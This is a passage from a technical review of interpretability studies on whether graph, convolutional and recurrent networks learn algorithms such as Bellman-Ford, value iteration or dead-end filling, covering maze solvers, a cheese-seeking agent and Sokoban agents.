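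### Forcing the algorithm in a larger network

Larger networks have enough parameters to fit a few small graphs in many ways. Nerem and colleagues saw this when they trained a one-layer network with 64 hidden units, once with a penalty on the weights and once without. Both versions reached a training error of 0.002. On new and mostly larger graphs, the relative error was 0.00008 with the penalty and 0.212 without it.

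Their main theorem uses a penalty that charges a fixed amount η for every parameter that is not zero:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average error} + \eta \times (\text{number of nonzero parameters})$$

Suppose a network has *L* message-passing layers, its small networks each have *m* layers, and it is trained to run *K* ≤ *L* steps of Bellman-Ford. The training set must include certain chosen graphs, and the penalty η must be less than 1/(2*M*(*mL* + *mK* + *K*)), where *M* is the total number of nodes in the training set that the source has reached. If the loss is then within ε of its lowest possible value, and ε < η, the network approximates *K* steps of Bellman-Ford on every graph whose non-negative edge lengths add up to less than the stand-in for infinity. The relative error is at most *M*ε in the theorem as stated and 2*M*ε in the detailed proof.

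The proof begins by counting weights. For two message-passing layers, two-layer small networks and two steps, *mL* + *mK* + *K* is 10. A network with ten weights set to 1 and the rest set to 0 runs two exact steps of Bellman-Ford. In each message-passing layer, two of these weights add the distance to the edge length, and three carry the result to the next layer.

Nerem and colleagues used two of the chosen graphs to show that no smaller number is enough. One graph is a single edge of length 1 between the source and another node, with correct answers 0 and 1. If the output of any update network did not depend on its inputs, both nodes would get the same embedding from it. Because the graph is symmetric, their embeddings would then stay identical through all later layers. Every layer of every update network therefore needs at least one nonzero weight, which accounts for *mL* of the total.

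The other graph has two parallel rows of nodes. Edges along a row have length 0, and diagonal edges between the rows have length 1. The source is at the start of the top row, so the far end of the top row is at distance 0 and the far end of the bottom row is at distance 1. The two rows are identical except at the source, and a layer can carry that difference one column further only if its messages depend on both the neighbour's embedding and the edge length. Reaching the far end takes *K* such layers, and each needs *m* + 1 weights to compute its messages.

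Given the limits on η and ε, a network that gives both ends of the ladder the same distance has an average error of at least 1/*M*, more than the total penalty for ten weights. An eleventh nonzero weight would add η to the loss, more than the permitted slack ε. A network that meets the theorem's condition therefore has exactly ten nonzero weights, and all its biases are zero.

With so few weights, each node effectively stores one number, and the network reduces to

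$$h_v \leftarrow \mu_k \min_u \big(h_u + \nu_k\, e_{uv}\big)$$

where μ and ν are positive multipliers for step *k*. The rest of the training set consists mostly of paths whose edge lengths vary, and these fix the multipliers up to a change of units. In a two-step network, the first step could multiply every distance by 3. The second step must then count each edge as 3 and divide the result by 3. On the corridor, such a network would store 3 for D, add 3 for the next edge, and divide the total by 3 to get 2 for C. Someone reading the weights would have to multiply across layers as well as within them to recognize the algorithm.

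### What the theorem assumes and what training achieves

The most important assumption is that the architecture takes a minimum over messages. The network therefore doesn't have to learn to keep the best option, which is the operation that distinguishes Bellman-Ford from diffusion. The theorem also depends on the sparsity penalty and the chosen graphs. Extra training graphs are allowed, but they increase *M*, which loosens the bound and requires a smaller η.

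The training labels also matter because they give the correct distance after exactly *K* steps, which teaches the network the algorithm's intermediate results. A proof for an agent trained by reward would have to start from a much weaker, less specific signal.

The theorem applies to networks whose loss is close to the global minimum, but it doesn't show that training will come that close. Gradient descent can't directly minimize a count of nonzero parameters, because the count doesn't change smoothly. In their experiments, Nerem and colleagues replaced the count with an L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to push unneeded weights to zero. They checked that the regularized networks also met the theorem's condition on the original loss. The lowest possible loss is known in advance, so the training loss can serve as a certificate that the network will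 work on every graph.

Their main experiment trained a two-layer network on two steps of the algorithm. The table gives its relative error on sparse random graphs, after one pass and after three passes in a row, which should amount to six steps:

| Nodes in graph | No penalty, one pass | L1 penalty, one pass | No penalty, three passes | L1 penalty, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0202 | 0.0036 | 0.0617 | 0.0022 |
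| 1,000 | 0.0183 | 0.0035 | 0.0951 | 0.0041 |

The network with the penalty had weights close to the sparse form in the proof, and the other did not. In another set-up, where only one number per node passed between the layers, the gap on graphs of 1,000 nodes was smaller (0.0180 with the penalty and 0.0308 without it). A network without the penalty can get fairly accurate distances on graphs far larger than any it trained on, even though its weights don't show the pattern that someone inspecting them would look for.

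### Smaller training sets and other algorithms

*Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) relaxed some of these conditions. For Bellman-Ford, it replaced the count of nonzero parameters with a weighted L1 penalty that gradient descent can minimize directly, and it cut the chosen training set to *K* + 1 paths. If the loss is within ε < 1/2 of its minimum, the network computes every *K*-step distance *x* to within ε(*x* + 1).

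Their result depends on other restrictions. The network must have exactly *K* layers, and each merged message must be a single number. Both the penalty and the edge lengths in the training set grow exponentially with *K*, which could rule out long routes, although Wittig and colleagues outline ways around this. They also do not guarantee that gradient descent will reach a low enough loss.

It usually did well in their experiments. On test graphs of 64 to 1,024 nodes, the error with the new penalty stayed at 0.0032 or 0.0033. An ordinary L1 penalty gave errors of 0.0053 to 0.0061. An L2 penalty, which penalizes the squares of the weights and so rarely makes any of them exactly zero, gave errors of 0.0133 to 0.0369 and made training less stable.

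Wittig and colleagues also prove a more general theorem. Suppose every possible input is close to one of a finite set of training examples. If the network is accurate on those examples, and neither its output nor the target algorithm's output changes much between nearby inputs, the network must be accurate on all inputs. The difficulty is defining "close" so that a finite set of examples is enough for graphs of every size. They show that this is possible for networks that merge messages by minimum, maximum, average, or a suitably normalized sum. The theorem covers a fixed number of Bellman-Ford steps, a truncated version of PageRank, and dynamic programs such as the knapsack problem when the number of stages is bounded.

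This general theorem is less useful to someone reading weights than the one for Bellman-Ford. It guarantees that the network's outputs are close to the algorithm's, but it doesn't force the weights into any particular form. It also covers both averaging and taking a minimum, so this kind of guarantee can't distinguish networks that choose the best option from those that don't.

Wittig and colleagues prove that no standard message-passing network can approximate shortest-path distances unless the input marks the source node. In their tests on random graphs with 64 nodes, the error was 0.97 without the mark and 0.003 with it.

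### Ten connections out of 18,240

A theorem about near-perfect training doesn't establish what a network trained in practice will contain. In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) repeated Nerem and colleagues' two-step set-up and searched the trained network for a circuit. The network had 18,240 connections between individual neurons. They trained it on graphs of at most six nodes and tested it on graphs of up to 200.

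MINAR scores each connection by comparing the network's run on a normal graph with its run on a corrupted copy. In the copy, every edge has length zero and the starting distances are swapped, so the source holds the stand-in for infinity and all other nodes hold 0. The score is the change in the sending neuron's activation multiplied by the sensitivity of the final output to the receiving neuron. This approximates the effect of removing the connection, without having to remove thousands of connections one at a time. MINAR then builds a circuit from complete paths from input to output that pass through the highest-scoring connections.

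The circuit it found had ten connections, the number that the theorem gives for this network. He and colleagues tested it by running it alone and by deleting it from the full network:

| Network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| Full network | 0.0578 |
| Ten-connection circuit alone | 0.0545 |
| Full network without the circuit | 21,871 |

The circuit did slightly better alone, so the other 18,230 connections contributed nothing useful. The last figure is so large because the test loss divides the true distance by the network's output, so the loss becomes huge when outputs are close to zero. The figure's exact size means little, but it shows that the network needs the circuit.

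He and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting weights. Each had a functionally identical circuit in different neurons, so anyone searching for this algorithm has to look for a pattern of connections and can't rely on where those connections are.

The full network did well on the test graphs after about 1,000 rounds of training, but the final circuit's ten connections did not work alone until about round 3,000. The smallest circuit that He and colleagues report had 73 connections at round 1,000 and 31 at round 2,000. They argue that the extra connections were necessary to the computation at that stage, and that the L1 penalty later condensed it. If training had stopped at round 1,000, the network would still have done well on the test graphs, but anyone looking for the ten-connection pattern would have had to recognize it in a circuit of 73 connections.

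An earlier version of the experiment comes closer to a network that learns the minimum for itself. In that version a node did not count as its own neighbour, so the built-in minimum covered only the offers from other nodes. The update network had to compare the best offer with the node's existing distance. MINAR found a 17-connection circuit that does so with ordinary units, using the identity

$$\min(a, b) = a - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$$

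One neuron takes 0.5905 times the best offer, subtracts 0.6102 times the existing distance, and replaces a negative result with zero. The two weights are nearly equal, so the neuron is active roughly when the offer is worse than the existing distance, and a later layer subtracts the excess. A programmer would use the same construction for the maximum in a Bellman backup, but here the network learned it in training. The circuit took much longer to settle, until around round 18,000.

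These results support one another, but they are not fully independent. Yusu Wang is an author of all three papers, and He et al. copied the training recipe that the theorem was written for.

### A shortcut that the tests missed

He and colleagues next trained a network to output both the shortest distance to each node and the node's *reachability*, meaning whether a path leads to it from the source. The natural algorithm for reachability is breadth-first flooding, and the input included a separate starting flag for it, set to 1 at the source and 0 elsewhere. The test set of 300 graphs included trees, which added more unreachable nodes. The network scored 100% for reachability on the test set.

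MINAR found a circuit of 11 connections that was almost identical to the Bellman-Ford circuit. It contained no separate flood. The reachability output was

$$-0.2927 \times (\text{internal distance}) + 2.6463$$

where a positive result means "reachable". The internal distance is the network's own distance estimate, possibly in different units. The formula turns negative when it exceeds about 9. Unreached nodes start with a distance of 1,000, far above the threshold, so the network identifies them correctly without ever running a flood.

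The formula implies that this shortcut would fail on a reachable node at the end of a very long edge. The node would also exceed the threshold, so the network would call it unreachable. The perfect test score implies that the test graphs contained few such nodes, if any. Those graphs differed greatly from the training graphs in size and shape, but there was no reason to vary their edge lengths because reachability doesn't depend on them. Reading the weights revealed that the network's answer does depend on edge length, and it also shows which inputs should make the network fail.

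The circuit alone scored 98.3% on reachability, slightly below the full network. Without the circuit, the network scored 82.0%, the same as labeling every node reachable.

### Ranking connections by weight

MINAR's scores depend on activations, so the method needs suitable inputs and a sensible way to corrupt them. He and colleagues also tried a cruder method that needs no inputs and ranks connections by the size of their weights. In the sparse Bellman-Ford network, it found the same ten connections as the more elaborate methods. The only method that did worse ranked connections by how sensitive the loss was to each weight, and it needed 12 connections. Weight size is enough to find the algorithm in this network because a penalty had pushed nearly all the other weights towards zero.

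They then trained a network on seven graph tasks, including Bellman-Ford, breadth-first search and depth-first search. Its shared core had 99,712 connections and was much less sparse. The network was also less accurate. On Bellman-Ford it scored 93.8% on graphs of 16 nodes and 82.6% on graphs of 80 nodes, and on depth-first search it scored only 36.4% on the larger graphs.

Here, ranking connections by weight size did worse than the other methods on most tasks, partly because it gives the same ranking for every task. It therefore can't distinguish the connections used for Bellman-Ford from those used for depth-first search. The sensitivity ranking, which had done worst in the sparse network, often beat the more elaborate scores.

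The better methods found similar circuits for related tasks. The circuits for Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra's algorithm and a third task that depends on edge lengths overlapped heavily, as did those for depth-first search and two tasks usually solved with it. He and colleagues evaluated these circuits by how well they reproduced the network's outputs and how much removing them changed those outputs. They had reduced the ten connections to an update rule, but did not do so for any of these circuits. The Bellman-Ford circuit therefore produces this network's shortest-path answers by a method that remains unidentified.

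## Convolutional and recurrent networks trained to solve mazes

The graph networks that learned Bellman-Ford took a minimum by design, and their training labels gave the correct distance after a set number of steps. Ordinary convolutional maze solvers have neither feature and are trained only on pictures of mazes paired with the finished routes. The most closely studied of these networks solves mazes far larger than any it was trained on, and its answer visibly spreads across the grid. However, the evidence suggests that it fills in dead ends rather than running value iteration.

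### Small mazes in training, large mazes in testing

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares. Walls take up squares too, so a 9×9 maze has only 25 cells joined by passages. The network outputs a grid that marks the squares on the route, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the true route exactly. The core of the network is a block of four convolutional layers that runs repeatedly with the same weights, so a user can run it more times to use more computation on a larger maze.

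Networks trained with 20 repetitions of the block solved about half of a set of 13×13 mazes. Five more repetitions raised this above 70%, with no further training. Networks of the same depth that did not share weights between blocks did worse. At 44 layers, for example, they solved 22.5% of the larger mazes, while the recurrent networks solved 29.7%. In one example, a recurrent network's output shows two candidate routes after four repetitions and matches the answer at the seventh, but a few squares are wrong again by the ninth.

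*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls this decay overthinking and introduces two changes to prevent it. One, called recall, feeds the original maze into the block at every repetition, so the problem is always available to the network. The other is a training method in which the network first runs for a random number of repetitions, then learns to reach the solution within a further random number, up to 30 in total. The network therefore has to learn an update that improves whatever partial answer it has, regardless of the repetition number.

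The resulting network, DT-Net (for "deep thinking"), was also trained only on 9×9 mazes and solved about 97% of 59×59 mazes on average. Without the change to training, networks solved 83%, and without recall they failed at this size. DT-Net also solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201×201 squares, using 2,000 repetitions, or more than 10,000 layers of computation. In 20 of the 26 failures, the output image had a single wrong pixel.

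Bansal and colleagues also let DT-Net solve a 13×13 maze for 50 repetitions and then set the block's activations to zero. The network solved the maze again. When they instead inserted activations from a different maze, the network returned to the solution of the maze in its input. They concluded that it seems to converge to a fixed point, a state that further repetitions leave unchanged. Value iteration would pass the same tests because it converges from any starting values. The tests show that DT-Net keeps using the maze in its input, but other methods could do that too.

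### How dead-end filling works

The corridor from A to E now has a side passage below C. The agent starts at A and the exit is at E.

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | B | C | D | E (exit) |
| wall | wall | F | wall | wall |
| wall | H | G | I | J |

A *dead end* is an open square, other than the start or exit, with only one open neighbour. Dead-end filling turns every dead end into a wall and repeats until there are none. Here the first pass fills H and J, which leaves I with only one open neighbour. The second pass fills I, which leaves G with only one, so the third pass fills G and the fourth fills F. C still has two open neighbours, B and D, so the process stops. Only the squares on the route from A to E are still open.

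This looks like a wave, because each pass changes squares next to those that the previous pass changed. The wave runs the opposite way from value iteration's, however. Value iteration starts at the exit and reaches the ends of the side passages late:

| Method | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 | Pass 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | D | C | B, F | A, G | H, I | J |
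| Dead-end filling | H, J | I | G | F | none | none |

Dead-end filling also computes no values. It stores one bit for each square, open or filled, and never compares routes. When it finishes, its memory does not indicate that D is closer to the exit than B. It works without this information because the training mazes have no loops, so each has only one route to the exit.

Dead-end filling can have almost the same weights as flooding. Suppose 1 means open and 0 means filled, and every passage starts at 1. The cross-shaped kernel from Earle and colleagues' hand-written flood then fills dead ends if the network subtracts 2 from each sum before clipping it. An open square with two open neighbours gives 3 − 2 = 1 and stays open, while one with a single open neighbour gives 2 − 2 = 0 and is filled. Walls need a large negative constant, as in the flood, and the start and exit need an extra 2 to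 keep them open. Because the two algorithms differ only in their constants and starting values, someone who examined only the kernels could not tell them apart.

A trained network's outputs show a similar process. In a copy of DT-Net retrained on 9×9 mazes and run on a 33×33 maze, clear dead ends soon turn negative in the output, which marks them as off the route, while the start and exit turn positive. Both signs then spread along the passages. A junction changes only when all but one of its passages have a sign, just as G stays open until the passages through H and I are gone. The training also favours a fast method like this, because it rewards good answers after any number of repetitions. But this interpretation is based on outputs from one maze, so it needs testing on mazes where dead-end filling and other methods would give different answers.

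DT-Net must also have some way to reopen filled squares, because it recovered after its activations were swapped for those from a different maze, which can mark part of the true route as filled. The hand-written rule can't reopen squares, so it would generally leave that part of the route filled.

### Loops and other starting points

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) ran these tests on DT-Net and PI-Net, a network of the same size that Anil and others had published in 2022. PI-Net is an *implicit network*, meaning that its output is defined as the state that its repeating block leaves unchanged. It was trained with varied starting activations and numbers of repetitions to encourage it to reach the same final state from any start.

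DT-Net and PI-Net trained on the same 9×9 mazes, which had no loops and always placed the start at a dead end. Earlier tests on larger mazes kept both restrictions. Under those conditions, Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99×99 when it ran for 3,000 repetitions. PI-Net's accuracy began to fall on mazes larger than 59×59.

They then added loops to the mazes, and both networks' accuracy fell sharply. Running the networks for more than 30 repetitions didn't help. In the example maze, if the wall between D and I becomes an open square, K, then C, D, K, I, G and F form a loop. Dead-end filling still removes H and J, but then stops, because every square on the loop has at least two open neighbours. It leaves F, G, I and K in the answer along with the direct route. With value iteration, the agent still takes the direct route, because D is one move from the exit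 and so C's best move is still to the right.

DT-Net failed the same way dead-end filling does, by leaving loops in its answer. Knutson and colleagues programmed the algorithm and compared its output with DT-Net's on about 143,000 mazes of many sizes and with varying numbers of loops. The two agreed on 98.8% of them. Agreement on mazes without loops is weak evidence, because every correct solver gives the same answer there, but the shared mistakes on mazes with loops are strong evidence for dead-end filling and against value iteration.

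PI-Net agreed with dead-end filling much less often. Its answers usually looked like the algorithm's with parts of the route missing, and any missing part counts as disagreement. Knutson and colleagues think PI-Net also learned an approximation of dead-end filling, but a less accurate one.

Their other test gives evidence against a perfect match with dead-end filling. They allowed the start to have more than one open neighbour, while keeping the mazes free of loops. This should make no difference to dead-end filling. If the start in the example moves from A to B, A becomes an ordinary dead end, and the first pass fills it. But DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72, and PI-Net's from 1.00 to 0.94. Accuracy was lower when the start had more open neighbours. Some wrong answers were off by one or two pixels, and others were missing large parts of the route.

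DT-Net's method therefore relies on a feature of the training mazes that the textbook algorithm doesn't need. Knutson and colleagues conclude that the network learned an approximate version of dead-end filling. Only a test that varied the start position revealed the difference. Larger mazes alone would not have revealed it, because the failure rate was about the same at every size.

Most of this evidence concerns final answers, which two algorithms can reach by different steps. Knutson and colleagues use "emulate" to mean that the answers match, even if the steps might not. They cite 2023 work by Schwarzschild and others as some evidence that the intermediate steps match too. None of this is a signature in the weights, which would require finding the filling rule in DT-Net's kernels.

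Etcheverry and colleagues' cellular automaton, which has a different design, also erased mazes from the dead ends inward. Filling dead ends may be easy to learn when the training examples show finished routes through mazes without loops. Knutson and colleagues suggest that networks like DT-Net may learn the simplest algorithm that fits their training data.

### Correct answers from activations that keep changing

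Value iteration stops changing its estimates once they are correct, so checking whether a network's activations also stop changing is one possible test for it. Bansal and colleagues reported that DT-Net's activations appear to do so. Knutson and colleagues examined them more closely by running the network for 3,000 repetitions and then recording its activations over the next 400.

They classified the results with *topological data analysis*, which describes the shape of a cloud of points. If the activations stop changing, the points form a single cluster. If the activations alternate between two states, the points form two clusters, and if they follow a closed path, the points form a cluster with a hole in it.

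On 9×9 mazes, DT-Net settled into a single state in 15 of 100 runs and alternated between two states in 79. On mazes from 19×19 to 59×59, it never settled into a single state, and it alternated between two states in 88 to 100 of 100 runs, depending on the size. In a few runs, it jumped between two loops of states and moved a little way around each one. PI-Net always settled into a single state.

How the activations moved was unrelated to accuracy. DT-Net solved all the large mazes in the size test without its activations settling, while PI-Net's activations settled and it still got some mazes wrong. This is possible because the final layers discard most of the information in the activations, so many internal states produce the same picture of a route, and training scores only the picture.

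A network that ran value iteration could in principle also have activations that never settle, for instance if it stored its values in one set of channels on odd repetitions and another on even ones. Whether activations settle is therefore poor evidence for or against value iteration. Activations that never settle also make detection harder in practice, because a probe trained on the activations at repetition 3,000 might fail at repetition 3,001.

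### Retraining on mazes with loops

A network trained on mazes with loops cannot succeed just by removing dead ends. It has to choose between routes, which value iteration is designed to do. Knutson and colleagues therefore retrained several networks on 9×9 mazes that contained some loops. They used DT-Net's architecture, a simpler implicit network called IT-Net (in place of PI-Net, which was hard to retrain), and a 30-layer non-recurrent network.

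When each wall had only a 1% chance of being opened, overall accuracy on the test mazes jumped, particularly for DT-Net. Knutson and colleagues interpret the jump as a possible sign that DT-Net had switched to a different class of algorithm, one that can handle loops.

Knutson and colleagues could not identify the algorithm the retrained networks used, although the original DT-Net had matched a known algorithm even in its errors. The retrained networks were more accurate overall but worse at solving mazes larger than those in training. Their mistakes followed no clear pattern, except that they became more common as the test mazes became less like the training mazes.

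IT-Net handled loops better than the other designs, even when it had trained on mazes without loops. In one maze with loops, it drew a route of length 9 that differed from the listed solution but was just as short. In another, it drew a valid route of length 11, though the shortest had length 8. Neither dead-end filling nor value iteration run to completion explains the second answer, because dead-end filling would have left the loops in and value iteration would have found the route of length 8.

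The retrained networks might run a poor approximation of value iteration, or a mixture of local heuristics that works on small mazes. Knutson and colleagues' results don't establish which. They do show that a network can get better at a task that requires comparing routes while its method becomes harder to recognize, which counts against the hope that more capable networks will contain cleaner algorithms.

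### A feed-forward agent with a movable goal

DT-Net outputs a whole route from a picture of a maze, whereas an agent chooses one move at a time. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning to find a piece of cheese in a maze. Its network has 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million parameters and no recurrence, so it has to compute each move in a single pass.

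In training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the agent had to choose between the two. A simple statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

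They found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network have activations that peak at the location of the cheese. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced their activations with ones from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

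They could also steer the agent by hand. Setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in a single channel, to a large positive value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. But the agent sometimes ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit. Mini and colleagues take this as a sign that the network also tracks the cheese in other ways that they didn't find.

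This is good causal evidence that the network represents a goal, but it doesn't reveal a planning algorithm. The 11 channels act like the reward map in a value iteration network, which marks the goal before any planning happens. A value function would instead decrease along the passages with distance from the cheese. Later layers must turn the goal's location into a move, but Mini and colleagues did not work out how. Those layers might compare routes, or combine a preferred direction with information about nearby walls.

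Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict whether the agent would go there, even after they accounted for the number of steps. This suggests that the agent's choice of goal doesn't depend on path values alone, because the values computed by value iteration depend on the length of the path through the maze, not on straight-line distance. The agent might still choose the cheese in some other way and then plan a route to it. But being able to redirect the agent by changing its goal channels doesn't show that it runs value iteration or any other search.

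### Networks that store the map in their weights

A convolutional network applies the same kernels everywhere, so its weights can encode how moves work in general but not the layout of a particular maze. A fully connected recurrent network, in which any unit can influence any other, can encode the layout as well. In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Jensen, Doohan and colleagues (2026) trained such networks and found the layout of the maze in their weights.

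The work began as a theory of planning in the brain. In the hand-built version, which they call a *spacetime attractor*, each unit stands for being at one location after a certain number of moves. If an agent plans to walk the corridor from A to E, the units for "B after one move", "C after two moves" and so on are all active at once. When the network settles, its activity satisfies

$$r_{\delta i} \propto e^{\beta R_{\delta i}} \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\, r_{\delta-1,j}\Big)\Big(\sum_k A_{ki}\, r_{\delta+1,k}\Big)$$

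Here *r* is the activity of the unit for location *i* after δ moves, *R* is the reward for being there at that time, and β sets how strongly reward counts. *A* is the maze's *adjacency matrix*, which has a 1 for each pair of locations connected by a single move and a 0 for every other pair. A unit is therefore most active when its location is rewarding at that time, can be reached from the location planned one move earlier, and leads to the location planned one move later.

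The last factor carries information about reward backwards through the maze, as a Bellman backup does. But it sums over the options instead of taking the best one, and it is combined with information carried forwards from the agent. The result is a planned path, whereas a value function would give a number for every location, including those off the path.

Jensen and colleagues then trained ordinary recurrent networks with 800 units on mazes with 16 locations. In the main task, each location had a random reward at each of six time steps, and the network learned to choose the move that started the most rewarding path. The training also penalized large weights and high activity. It did not require the network to represent later steps of the plan.

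The weights of the trained networks can't be interpreted directly, because nobody knows what each unit represents. Jensen and colleagues simulated six million trials and used the activity to find directions that predict where the agent will be after each number of moves. They then rewrote the weights in terms of these directions. The connections between one time step and the next correlated at 0.91 with the adjacency matrix of the network's own maze, and at 0.72 with those of other mazes. The second correlation is high partly because all the mazes lie on the same small grid and share many possible moves. Jensen and colleagues excluded the connections between the present and the next move from both figures, because the network was trained to output a neighbouring location, and this alone could have produced a match.

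The weights encode the maze's transitions, which is closer to a weight-level finding than anything known about DT-Net. But the method also relies on activity, because the 800 units were labelled using their activity in simulated trials. Without those labels, the adjacency matrix would not have been visible in the weights.

The pattern also depends on the task. Networks trained to reach a fixed or moving goal did not reliably learn explicit representations of future steps. They learned simpler solutions, which failed on the harder task with changing rewards. Reaching a fixed goal is the usual maze problem, so a search for this pattern in an ordinary maze solver could easily find nothing. When Jensen and colleagues trained networks on mazes whose walls changed from trial to trial, the weights stored a general set of possible moves, and inputs about the walls switched off the blocked ones.

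In the published reviews of *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, one referee objected that most of the planning may already be done in the reward inputs, since they give the reward for every location at every future time. The objection is partly fair, because the network never has to predict the rewards. But it still has to compute which locations the agent can reach in time and which sequence of moves collects the most reward. Value iteration would also perform this part of planning.

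These networks had to learn their planning method. The earlier agent in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) had a built-in ability to imagine sequences of actions and learned when to use it.

### What a visible wave can establish

The clearest pictures of a wave come from *NeuralSolver* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024), a recurrent maze solver whose algorithm is unknown. Like the GPPN, it has an LSTM memory at each location of the grid. In one task it receives the whole maze and outputs only the next move. After training on images up to 15 pixels wide, it chose the right move in every test maze in images 129 pixels wide. A version of DT-Net adapted to the same task did so in 74% of them.

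For each repetition, Esteves and colleagues plotted how far each location's memory was from its final state. The memory settles at more and more locations as the network runs. In their main example, the choice of move stays uncertain until the tenth repetition, when the settled region reaches the agent and the network's output strongly favors moving down.

Value iteration would look like this, with correct values arriving from the goal and settling the agent's choice. Dead-end filling could look much the same. Suppose the agent in the original example, without K, starts at C. Value iteration reaches C in the second sweep and shows that the best move is to the right. Dead-end filling removes A and B in its first two passes and the last of the side passage in its fourth, which leaves moving right as the only way out. In both cases the agent's choice is uncertain for a while and then becomes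 clear. A flood from the exit that records the direction it came from would also give this result.

Their plots show when each location stops changing, but not what it stores. The order in which locations settle would help distinguish value iteration from dead-end filling, since value iteration settles squares in order of distance from the goal and dead-end filling starts at the tips of side passages. Mazes with loops would help more, but ruling out a flood would still require a test like the corridor with two unequal exits.

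Almost any method built from local updates has to pass information from square to square. A maze solver that uses such a method will therefore tend to produce a visible front whatever it computes, so the front alone doesn't show that the network is running value iteration.

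## The Sokoban agent: evidence from behaviour and activations

Researchers studied an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and decoded its intended moves from its activations while it was still working them out. When they altered those activations, the agent acted differently. This is strong evidence that the agent plans, but it is much less clear that its planning resembles value iteration.

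### The game and the size of its value function

In Sokoban, an agent on a grid has to push every box onto a target square. It moves one square at a time and pushes a box by stepping into it. It can't pull a box, push two at once, or push one into a wall. Suppose the agent is at A in the corridor from A to E, with a box at B and a target at D. Two steps to the right put the box on the target. A third step pushes the box to E, where it is stuck, because the agent would have to stand beyond the end of the corridor to push it back.

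The levels in this research have four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 playing area. The agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

A state in Sokoban is the arrangement of the whole board, not just the agent's position. On an open 8×8 board, an agent and four identical boxes can be arranged in about 38 million ways, and full value iteration would need a value for each. The agent's memory holds fewer than 20,000 numbers, so it can't store them all. If the agent runs value iteration, it must use a simplified version of the problem, such as moving one box at a time with one value per square.

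### The DRC(3,3) agent

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the agent's architecture, Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Each layer is a convolutional LSTM, which keeps an LSTM memory at every square of the grid, as the GPPN does. DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs them in order three times before each action, for a total of nine layer computations. Each pass through the three layers is called a *tick*. The network's memory carries over from one action to the next.

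The kernels in these layers are three squares wide, so they move information by at most one square per layer. But the network also takes the average and maximum of each channel over the whole board and feeds the results back to every square, which lets some information travel faster.

Guez and colleagues trained the agent by *model-free reinforcement learning*, so it learned from rewards without a model of how moves change the board. They did not build in a search procedure or a Bellman backup. The network does output an estimate of total future reward, but only a single number for the current board. The training method uses this estimate to judge moves.

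After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels, while a value iteration network that Guez and colleagues adapted to Sokoban solved 56%. On plain navigation, the value iteration network learned faster at first and finished slightly behind, at 97% against 99%. Built-in value iteration over squares therefore suits finding a route much better than pushing boxes.

Two later studies looked inside DRC(3,3) agents: Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, and Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Each team trained its own agent:

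| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Symbolic code for the contents of each square, 8×8 | Colour image with one pixel per square, 10×10 including outer walls |
| Training steps | 250 million | 2 billion |
| Penalty per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| New levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |

A result that holds for both agents is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the studies are not fully independent. They share an author, and Taufeeque and colleagues adapted some of their probes from Bush and colleagues.

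### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should generalize to new situations, learn from little data, and do better with more time to think. To test the last property, they forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. On medium-difficulty levels, this raised the DRC's success rate by about 5%, while an ordinary LSTM without convolutions did not improve.

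Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar gain of 4.7 percentage points from six thinking steps. With these steps, the agent solved an additional 6.9% of all levels but failed 2.2% that it had solved without them. On levels that it solved only with extra time, the agent tended to push its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time. Extra time seems to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes that make the level unsolvable.

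Bush and colleagues designed levels to test this. Each level has a corridor with one entrance. One target is on the entrance square, and another box and target are at the far end. The agent starts next to a box that it can immediately push onto the entrance target, but doing so seals the corridor. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, one when it was 6, two when it was 10, and three when it was 14.

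Each extra thinking step thus handled about four more squares of corridor. We would expect this if information about the far end had to travel to the entrance before the agent could choose well. Value iteration would behave this way, but so would a flood fill or a set of learned heuristics that slightly improves a rough guess on every tick. DT-Net also solves larger mazes when it runs for longer, and it appears to fill in dead ends.

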